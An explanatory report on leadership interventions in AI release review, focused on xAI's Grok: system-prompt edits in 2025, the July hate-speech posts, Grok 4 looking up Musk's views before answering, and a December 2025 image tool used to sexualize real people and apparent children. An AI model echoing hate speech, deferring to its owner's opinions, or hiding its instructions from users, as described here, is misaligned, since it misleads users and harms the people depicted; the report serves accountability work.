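# How founders and chief executives change AI models, and what happens to internal release review

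## How a change to a model reaches users, and who can stop it

Release review is the set of checks an AI company runs on a new or changed model before users get it. Companies run these checks because nobody can reliably predict how a language model will behave from how its makers built it. For example, a change meant to make a chatbot warmer can also make it agree with things it shouldn't, and the company may not find out unless someone tests for it.

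Founders and chief executives sometimes intervene in this process by asking for a particular change, promising a feature before reviewers have finished with it, or shipping despite an objection. Journalists, litigants and the companies themselves have described such episodes at xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok chatbot; at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under Sam Altman; at Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg; and at Google. The accounts conflict in places, and in some it is unclear whether there was much of a review to weaken.

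### Ways of changing a model

A chatbot is a trained model with a good deal of software around it, and a company can change its behavior at several points.

The quickest way to change how a model behaves is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that the company places in front of every conversation, such as "keep answers short" or "don't take sides on abortion". This requires no retraining. One person with access to the live file can do it in minutes, and every new conversation then starts from the new instructions. Users normally can't see the prompt. Outsiders learn of an edit if the company publishes its prompts or if somebody gets the model to repeat them, but the second method is unreliable because a model can also make up a plausible prompt. The effects of even a one-sentence edit are hard to foresee, because it applies to millions of conversations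 that its writer never pictured.

Post-training is slower than editing a prompt and changes the model more deeply. After the main training run, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text, the company trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This shapes its manner, its values and what it refuses. A round typically takes days or weeks and requires a team of researchers and engineers and a lot of computing. Nobody can read the result the way they can read an edited prompt, because the change is spread across billions of numbers. Users may notice that the chatbot has become chattier or more stubborn without knowing why. If the change goes wrong, the usual quick remedy is to restore the previous version, since there is no single line to delete.

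Filters are separate programs, often small models, that check what a user types or what the main model produces and block some of it. Building a new filter can take weeks, but a single engineer can loosen an existing one in a few minutes by raising the score at which it blocks something. People notice a tighter filter at once because it blocks their requests, while a looser one shows only when somebody asks for something forbidden and gets it. Filters, refusal training and limits on the product together make up a model's safeguards.

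Product features are the most visible kind of change. They determine what people can do with the model, such as editing a photograph, talking to a flirtatious character or turning on an adult setting. A feature usually takes weeks or months to develop and involves designers, engineers and lawyers, so many people inside the company know about it before it launches. But a finished feature is often kept off by a software switch, and one person can very quickly turn it on or extend access from paying subscribers to everyone.

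Someone also has to choose which version to release. Late in development, a company often has several candidates that it trained slightly differently, and choosing one affects how the released model behaves even though nobody edits anything. The candidates take weeks to make, but the decision can be made in one meeting or by one person. Outsiders can see almost nothing of this decision, because the company never releases the rejected candidates and can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

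Review is difficult because the effort behind a change is a poor guide to its effect. A new model takes months to build and has a launch date, which gives everyone an obvious time to test it. A one-line prompt edit has no such time unless the company creates one through change control, the rules on who may alter a live system, who must approve the change and what record the company keeps.

### What reviewers do, and what they can stop

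OpenAI published its own list of checks after the problems with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Companies differ in the details, but the general sequence is roughly as follows.

1. Someone proposes a change and states what it is for.
2. Testers run automated evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts with scored answers, and compare the scores with those of the version already live.
3. People try to make the model misbehave by hand, an exercise called red-teaming. For a powerful new model, specialists also test for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, usually under a safety framework, the company's published policy on what it tests for and what it does about the results.
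4. Reviewers write up what they found, and somebody decides whether to ship.
5. The company releases the change to a small share of users, watches what happens, and then widens the release or reverses it.

A prompt edit might get all of this review, a ten-minute look from a colleague, or no review at all. Some of that variation is sensible, since fixing a typo doesn't require red-teaming.

The first three steps produce information. At the fourth, the decision depends on whether the reviewers have blocking authority, meaning the power to stop a release, or can only advise against one. One way to tell is to ask what happens if the reviewers say no and nobody does anything further. The change stays off if they can block it, but if they can only advise, it ships on schedule with a memo recording their objection.

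A company can set up the system that holds the live prompt to reject any edit until a second person approves it, as programmers commonly do with ordinary code. But someone has administrator rights over that system, and someone hires and fires the second person. A reviewer who can stop every product manager may therefore still be unable to stop the chief executive.

A leadership intervention is a founder or top executive directly causing a change in how a model behaves or when it ships. The term is neutral. A chief executive might order a stricter filter after reading about someone the product hurt, or hold back a launch that the product team badly wants. Leaders answer for what the company sells, so it makes sense that they have a say in it, and sometimes they will be right and the reviewers wrong. An intervention can bypass review whether it loosens a safeguard or tightens one, and tightening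 doesn't guarantee a good result. A hurried instruction never to discuss self-harm, for example, can also make the model turn away a nurse or a frightened parent.

### Five ways a review fails

Suppose a company's chatbot has the line "Do not suggest doses of prescription medicines" in its system prompt. The chief executive finds the line fussy and wants it removed.

In an override, reviewers object to a change and someone with more authority ships it anyway. Here the reviewers test the chatbot without the line and find that it sometimes recommends a normal dose to people who have mentioned kidney disease. They write a note describing this and advising against the edit. The chief executive reads the note and has the line deleted.

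In a bypass, nobody asks the reviewers about the change, so they never make a decision that could be overruled. For example, the chief executive texts an engineer on Saturday night, the engineer deletes the line from the live prompt, and the reviewers find out on Monday from a user's complaint.

A leader makes an advance commitment by promising a feature or a date in public before review is finished. For example, a chief executive might post that the chatbot will "finally talk straight about medicines" from Tuesday, when the reviewers only receive the edit on Monday. The reviewers can still reject it, but the chief executive would then have to back down publicly, whereas a rejection before the post would have meant only a few days' delay.

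A review can also go through every step and be too weak to stop a harmful change. The edit may pass because the only reviewer on duty has forty others in the queue and a standard test set with no questions about doses. Or the reviewer may spot the problem and report it to a manager who isn't required to reply. Too few staff and too little power look alike from outside, because both leave a record of a completed review.

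The last way is to remove the people who object. Suppose a reviewer stopped a similar edit in the spring, the company moved that reviewer to another team in the summer, and the replacement approves this one in the autumn. No one has overridden or bypassed the review, but colleagues who saw the transfer may now be less willing to object.

A real case can fall into more than one of these categories. A public promise often comes first, and an override follows when the reviewers aren't ready in time. The categories still matter because each requires different proof. Showing an override requires evidence that reviewers objected and that the person who shipped the change knew it. Showing a bypass requires evidence that the company had a review the change should have gone through. If the imaginary company never required anyone to check prompt edits, the Saturday deletion didn't bypass a review,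 and the fault is the missing rule. A transfer proves little by itself, since people change jobs for many reasons.

### Founder control

Reviewers answer to managers, managers answer to the chief executive, and the chief executive normally answers to a board of directors that can dismiss them. Founder control is a founder's ability to decide company matters regardless of the board, through voting shares, board appointments or the loyalty of the staff. Founders commonly get this control through dual-class stock, which gives their shares more votes than the shares the public can buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

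Musk has more control over his company than anyone else discussed here. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the offering, he would have about 82.4% of the votes afterwards and could decide the election of the whole board. He is also chief executive and chairman. That month, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) complained to the company that buyers of the ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" in its governance.

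At Meta, Zuckerberg is likewise founder, chairman and chief executive. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that he held 60.8% of the votes on April 1, 2026, with only about 13.5% of the shares, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts at its parent company, Alphabet, in 2019 but together still control 52.7% of Alphabet's votes. All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026 failed.

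Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, splits control between two bodies. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the directors. No founder can cast the 50.1% alone. Lichtenberg explained that if most of the co-founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the public's, and that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The blogger Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees together can overrule the trust's majority.

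Altman has the weakest position on paper. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the operating company and replace them at any time. The Foundation held only 26% of the equity when the arrangement took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft. Altman was one of eight Foundation directors OpenAI listed in mid-2026, and the Foundation has since announced another, the researcher Paul Christiano.

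Yet when OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, the dismissal lasted only four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. Altman had no controlling block of shares, but the support of employees was enough to get him reinstated.

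### Kinds of evidence

Chief executives and reviewers mostly deal with each other in private. The exception is an advance commitment, which anyone can read. For everything else, there are five kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

A company's admission is good evidence of what it admits, especially if the admission is embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence of the surrounding facts, because the company chooses the wording. If a company says "An employee removed the line about doses without approval," the statement establishes that the line was removed and suggests that someone should have approved the change, but it leaves open who asked the employee to make it.

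Sworn testimony can fill that gap. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can usually question them. The engineer from the Saturday night example could testify about the text message. But witnesses forget, some have a stake in the outcome, and they can speak with authority only about what they saw or heard themselves.

Internal documents have the advantage that people wrote them before they knew how the dispute would turn out. A reviewer's email objecting to the edit proves that the reviewer objected on that date, but not that the chief executive opened it. Whoever leaked the email or filed it in court also chose it from a larger set of documents, which may include a reply that nobody released.

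A court allegation is one side's version of events. Lawyers need some basis for making it, but no one has tested it at the start of a case, and a judge who lets a lawsuit proceed has often only assumed that the allegations are true. Complaints sometimes quote emails or chat messages, and those quotations deserve more weight than the lawyers' own wording.

Anonymous accounts reach the public through journalists, who usually know who the source is and may have checked the story with others. These accounts are often the only evidence of what people said in a meeting. Readers can't judge whether the source attended the meeting or left the company angry, so an account is stronger when several people independently describe the same meeting, and stronger still when a document matches what they describe. If one unnamed former employee says the chief executive "ignored safety", readers learn little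 more than that someone made the accusation.

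## Grok's instructions and political answers in 2025

Grok has its own website but also works inside X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag @grok under a post and get a public reply. A bad instruction therefore reaches a large audience almost at once. This happened three times in 2025, and each time users complained publicly before xAI explained anything.

### February: Musk, Trump and misinformation

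xAI released Grok 3 in the week of February 17. Within days, users were posting screenshots in which it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation, and put Donald Trump first when asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI dealt with the death penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt that kept Grok off the subject.

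By February 23, users had found another line. VentureBeat reported that an X user called Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of Grok's instructions, which included a direction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nobody has published when the line went live, but Grok 3 was less than a week old when users found it.

Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the line that weekend. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) quotes his account. He said a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. "Elon was not involved at any point," he wrote. He also argued that the system was working as it should, since xAI let users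 inspect its prompts.

The most useful detail in this company admission is that, by Babuschkin's account, one new hire could change what Grok told everybody without anyone else's approval. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really edit the prompt without review. The Decoder's account was somewhat different: reviewers missed the change before a larger update went out. If that is right, xAI had a check that failed, whereas Babuschkin's account suggests the employee didn't have to pass one.

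Babuschkin's denial on Musk's behalf is clear, and no public evidence contradicts it, but he worked for Musk and wasn't under oath. His point about openness also needs qualifying, because the prompt included an instruction that Grok never display it. Babuschkin said this was only to stop Grok from including its instructions in replies by accident.

In April, The Decoder found that Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump when asked for the biggest source of misinformation, and now answered that the source was hard to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave this answer however the reporter phrased the question, and The Decoder took this as a sign that the change was deliberate. That is a reasonable guess, but no instruction surfaced this time to confirm it.

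### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, somebody changed the prompt for the Grok bot that replies to people on X. That day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated topics such as Medicaid cuts and the renaming of HBO Max. When a user asked it to confirm a baseball pitcher's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. There is no evidence that South Africa has organized killings of white farmers, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025).

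xAI described the new instruction only as one that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok itself supplied a fuller text when users asked. In that version, the prompt told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to work this into unrelated answers. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treated this as unreliable. The wording does match how Grok was behaving, but Grok could have produced it for that very reason.

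xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters for more than a day. It called the change to Grok's prompt "unauthorized" and wrote that somebody had circumvented its existing code review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI later blamed the same change for a reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

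xAI did not name the person responsible. Suspicion fell on Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares claims about violence against white people there, and posted several more the day after the incident. His posts show that he cared about the subject, but so might an employee who hoped to please him. In February Babuschkin had specifically ruled Musk out. In May xAI's statement left the question open, and Musk had not commented when Platformer published.

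IT-Online quoted xAI's promise of three remedies. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a 24-hour monitoring team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### July: the Hitler posts

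Musk had been complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On June 21 he asked X users for "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use for training. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On July 4 Musk said that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference.

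Over that holiday weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them.

On July 8, Grok began posting that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with this, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), written by a bipartisan group of legislators, says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

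xAI's full explanation, which a Dutch web page titled *Groks instructies* reproduces, did not blame the lines that xAI had just added. It blamed a software update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Other software assembles the text that the model receives before it writes a reply on X, and the update caused that software to attach an old set of instructions that xAI had retired. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. the next day, so the old instructions were live for about sixteen hours.

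To find the cause, xAI's engineers tested the instructions separately and identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI wrote that together these made Grok go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. Musk had already written on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

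The timing supports this account. The new "politically incorrect" line had been live since about July 6, but the worst posts began only after the update on the night of July 7. xAI removed the line after the incident and restored it on July 15, which suggests that the company really believed something else had caused the posts.

But the account doesn't explain why a few sentences could push the model so far. The software developer Simon Willison, who had first suspected the newly published lines, quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a prompt edit couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking was right, Grok's refusal training was already weak. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a July 12 post in which Musk came close to agreeing. He complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation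 model level", meaning the trained model beneath the prompt. On the same day, xAI wrote that the root cause was independent of the underlying model. The two statements put the problem in different places, but they don't flatly contradict each other, because Musk was writing about the general difficulty of avoiding both "woke" and Hitler-praising answers.

xAI also described its release review in some detail. Before connecting a new model to the X bot, it wrote, it evaluates the model alone, then tests and red-teams the complete bot, and tries out the prompt on a range of the kinds of people who use X. It didn't explain whether the update of July 7 went through any of this. Either xAI didn't treat a software update as a change to Grok's behavior and so never tested it as one, or it tested the update and missed the retired instructions. Nobody has produced evidence that a reviewer objected,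 so there is no basis for calling it an override.

### Musk's complaints and Grok's answers

By xAI's account, the incidents were accidents. The company made other changes on purpose, and The New York Times measured their effect in an analysis published in September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* (2025) describes the method. Reporters used Grok's API, the connection for software developers, to ask it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. With each question they supplied a system prompt that xAI had used at some point, to recreate how Grok would have answered then. They collected thousands of answers.

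According to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by July 11, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That is at least 21 questions to the right and roughly 14 to the left. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* (2025) notes that the first update after the Hitler posts moved the answers well to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days.

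The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant, since a bias built into the model should have appeared there too. The method is limited because reporters can replay only the prompts they know about, and xAI's published prompts did not include the retired instructions that the company blamed in July.

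Some of the changes closely followed a complaint from Musk. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok, using its mid-May prompt, declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June it told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support, and Musk promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, Grok answered the question about violence since 2016 by saying that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

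WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts another change, which took less than a day. Grok had told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk wrote that he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises. Someone could have reviewed a one-line edit in those few hours, but only by working overnight, knowing that Musk had already promised the change.

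In his posts, Musk criticized particular answers, promised to change them and asked the public for training material. On July 12 he wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", which is the strongest evidence that he worked on the prompt himself. The post doesn't show whether he edited the live prompt or only drafts, or whether anyone had to approve what he wrote.

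Musk probably ordered the edits that followed his complaints, but this is an inference from how often the same sequence occurred and how much control he has over the company. The Times wrote only that the shifts "appear, in some cases" to reflect his political priorities, according to the opening reprinted in Telecomlive's *How Elon Musk is remaking Grok in his image* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, also found it unclear in July whether he was driving the changes. Nothing public shows that he wrote or requested the February or May instructions, or that he overruled a reviewer.

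Employees could also have acted on what they thought Musk wanted. This would fit Babuschkin's account of February, when someone added a line protecting Musk because "they thought it would help". It would also fit internal documents that Business Insider obtained. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that, in these documents, xAI advised the workers who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". Such labels can be used in post-training, so xAI may have been training the model toward its owner's preferences as well as editing its prompt. The documents don't establish that Musk wrote the guidance.

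### Grok 4 and its missing safety report

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after it had shut down the bot on X. It had planned the launch before the incident. Within a day or so, users noticed that when they asked about a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered. Jeremy Howard, an Australian researcher, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it looked up Musk's posts on the topic first. The news agency AFP asked whether humans should colonize Mars, and Grok 4 again began with Musk's latest posts and then gave his view as its main answer, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily.

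On July 15 xAI confirmed the behavior. According to its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasons that an AI has no opinions of its own but knows that xAI made it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order to match the company. If that is right, nobody told Grok to defer to Musk, and a reviewer would not have found the problem by reading the prompt. The reviewer would have had to ask the finished model political questions and check what it searched for. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

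Outsiders couldn't check whether xAI had run such a test, because Grok 4 came out without a system card, the report AI companies publish on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies had promised to be open about their risk assessments. xAI had also missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing a safety framework. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) notes that Google and OpenAI had published some of their reports late, whereas xAI seemed to have skipped its report altogether. The company did not answer questions about whether a card existed or would follow, but it published one that August, more than a month after the launch.

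Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote that it had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at rival Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Hendrycks was in a position to know that tests took place, but readers can't tell from his statement whether the results gave xAI a reason to delay the release, or whether anyone at the company could have delayed it.

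### What became of the May promises

The first real test of the May remedies came less than eight weeks later, and whatever monitoring xAI had by then didn't lead to a quick shutdown. xAI wrote that it observed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8", but it didn't disable the bot until 3:13 in the afternoon, at least three hours later.

The approval rule xAI had promised covered edits to the prompt. In July, an update to other software changed the instructions the model received, and whoever made the update may never have touched the prompt file. An approval rule for that file alone would not have caught the change. In their July 21 letter, the legislators asked xAI what checks it had put in place since May, what testing it did before updates, and whether it had followed a different process for the July change. After the incident, xAI announced further "pre-release processes" for the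 bot, again without describing them.

Publishing Grok's instructions had mixed results. Reporters and programmers could see the July 6 edit within about a day, and xAI also published its fixes for Grok 4. But Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct did not appear in the published history. That history began only in May, so xAI may have retired the line before it started publishing. Even so, for sixteen hours in July the public copy did not match the instructions Grok was using. Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and urged the company to automate the updates.

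For a while xAI was still more open about its system prompts than most of its rivals. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI regularly published prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the X bot, among others. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps.

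xAI then seems to have stopped updating its published prompts. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks xAI's GitHub collection, listed the collection as inactive, with the last change six months earlier. The old prompts were still online. xAI may have left Grok's prompt unchanged during those six months, although it had made at least three changes in ten days in July 2025. Willison wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. There is no public sign that xAI has resumed publishing Grok's prompts since.

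Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, had a similar lapse. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that its review of edits had stopped without an announcement. In July 2026, however, xAI published the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the main system prompt. Willison presumed that xAI was trying to win back trust, because users had just discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company. The release did not include the chatbot's prompt.

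## Grok's sexual content and image editing, 2025 to 2026

While Musk was complaining about Grok's politics, xAI was relaxing its limits on sexual material through written instructions, training data, new characters and new product features. In December 2025 it gave everyone on X a tool for editing photographs with Grok. Within days, people were using it to undress real women, and some of the pictures appeared to show children. xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

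Much of what outsiders know about the company's decisions comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom spoke anonymously. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed requests for comment.

### The push for users in 2025

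In spring 2025, xAI asked members of its human data team, who help shape Grok's responses, to sign a waiver. It warned that their jobs would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver, and reporters obtained a copy. The waiver alone is weak evidence that xAI wanted Grok to produce such material, since a company that wants to block it also needs people to look at it.

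The change in labeling rules is stronger evidence. According to three people, xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it. Two said this had changed by summer. One worker on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nude images of people, and another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. If these anonymous accounts are right, xAI dropped a safeguard in post-training.

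Musk left his government post in May and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping at the office. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. Soon after his return, human resources sent the human data team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material.

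Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion character. The reporters obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained Ani's instructions. These included "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and directions to be extremely jealous and sexually forward. Another companion's instructions were to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. In a risk assessment, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, criticized "streaks" and relationship levels that unlocked special clothing for the characters. In August, xAI added a "Spicy" mode for adult images and video.

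The company's leaders knew about all of this, since they were selling it. It is less clear how much of it Musk personally ordered. Anything that kept people talking raised the metric, so employees might have chosen sexual content for that reason, without an instruction from him. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, said on the record that he often showed her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". She was in a custody dispute with him and was the subject of sexualized Grok images. "Based" is slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions, so he may have meant Grok's politics rather than sexual content.

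### Warnings inside X and xAI

According to two people, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They had reason to worry because X usually found child abuse images by matching uploads against a database of known illegal pictures, which wouldn't include a picture that Grok had just made.

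Users also complained publicly that Grok was undressing women on request, and one X post about it in June got more than 27 million views. The worker on the image generator began seeing such requests that spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The estimate is one person's impression, but it suggests that a tester who typed in a few obvious requests would have found the problem.

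xAI owned X, yet X's safety staff struggled to work out which xAI team they should contact. xAI's own AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, according to two people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so image editing may not have been its responsibility at all. Other safety duties fell to a few senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behavior. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, weeks before the surge in images. Siddiqui and colleagues did not report why they left, and the timing alone doesn't show that anyone pushed them out or that they quit in protest.

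These accounts come close to describing an override, but the warnings were about a type of harm, and nobody has described a reviewer examining the December tool and advising against its release. The accounts also don't identify the managers who received the warnings, so it is unclear whether Musk or whoever approved the launch had read them. xAI may also never have made anyone responsible for approving a feature like this.

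### Image editing comes to X

Most large AI companies had restricted editing images of real people. After xAI merged its editing tools into X in December, anyone with an account could alter a stranger's photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the launch to December 29.

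On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Requests then rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 in the previous nine days. Musk's posts came two days after the tool launched, so the count doesn't show how much of the rise came from his publicity and how much from the tool itself.

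The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, produced the best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized and found 101 sexualized images of people who appeared to be children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, these counts give about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

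The sample is large enough that the first estimate has a sampling error of only around 1%. The second rests on only 101 pictures, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every picture correctly. CCDH may have misjudged some, because it is difficult to guess the age of a person in an artificial image. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the classification as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson told SW Londoner that the sample was manually reviewed. Both could be true if people checked the software's choices.

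CCDH also used a broad definition, counting anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not consider consent, so a woman who asked for a beach picture of herself would count, and the 3 million figure is not the number of victims. But the sample covered only public posts on X and left out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

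Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case. Readers who distrust CCDH because of that dispute can compare its estimate with two others. Conger and colleagues ran AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and counted only sexualized images of women. They conservatively estimated that these made up 41% of all the images Grok posted in the period they studied, or 1.8 million. The research group AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% showed people in minimal attire. The definitions differ, but all three groups found sexualized or barely clothed people in a large share of the images Grok was posting.

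### The restrictions, and what xAI gained

On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Critics said this still allowed the abuse for anyone who paid. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). xAI was able to greatly reduce the problem within two weeks, so it probably could have launched the tool with similar limits.

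After the fix, Grok still edited images to put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rule also didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could make more explicit pictures. xAI said the app would block such images in places where they were illegal, but reporters found that American users could still create them. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still on X on January 15.

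No public account identifies who ordered the restrictions, but Musk at least spoke for the company on what Grok could produce. He announced part of the policy himself, writing that in the United States, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans".

Grok gained users throughout the scandal. Average daily downloads of its app from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. The app rose into the top ten of Apple's ranking of free apps, where it had been dozens of places below ChatGPT. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said on January 6 that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history. He didn't mention the images. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in one country's app store after another. Some of the new users had probably just heard about Grok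 in the news, so these figures don't show how many came for the editing tool. But xAI had no obvious loss of users while it was deciding how much to restrict Grok.

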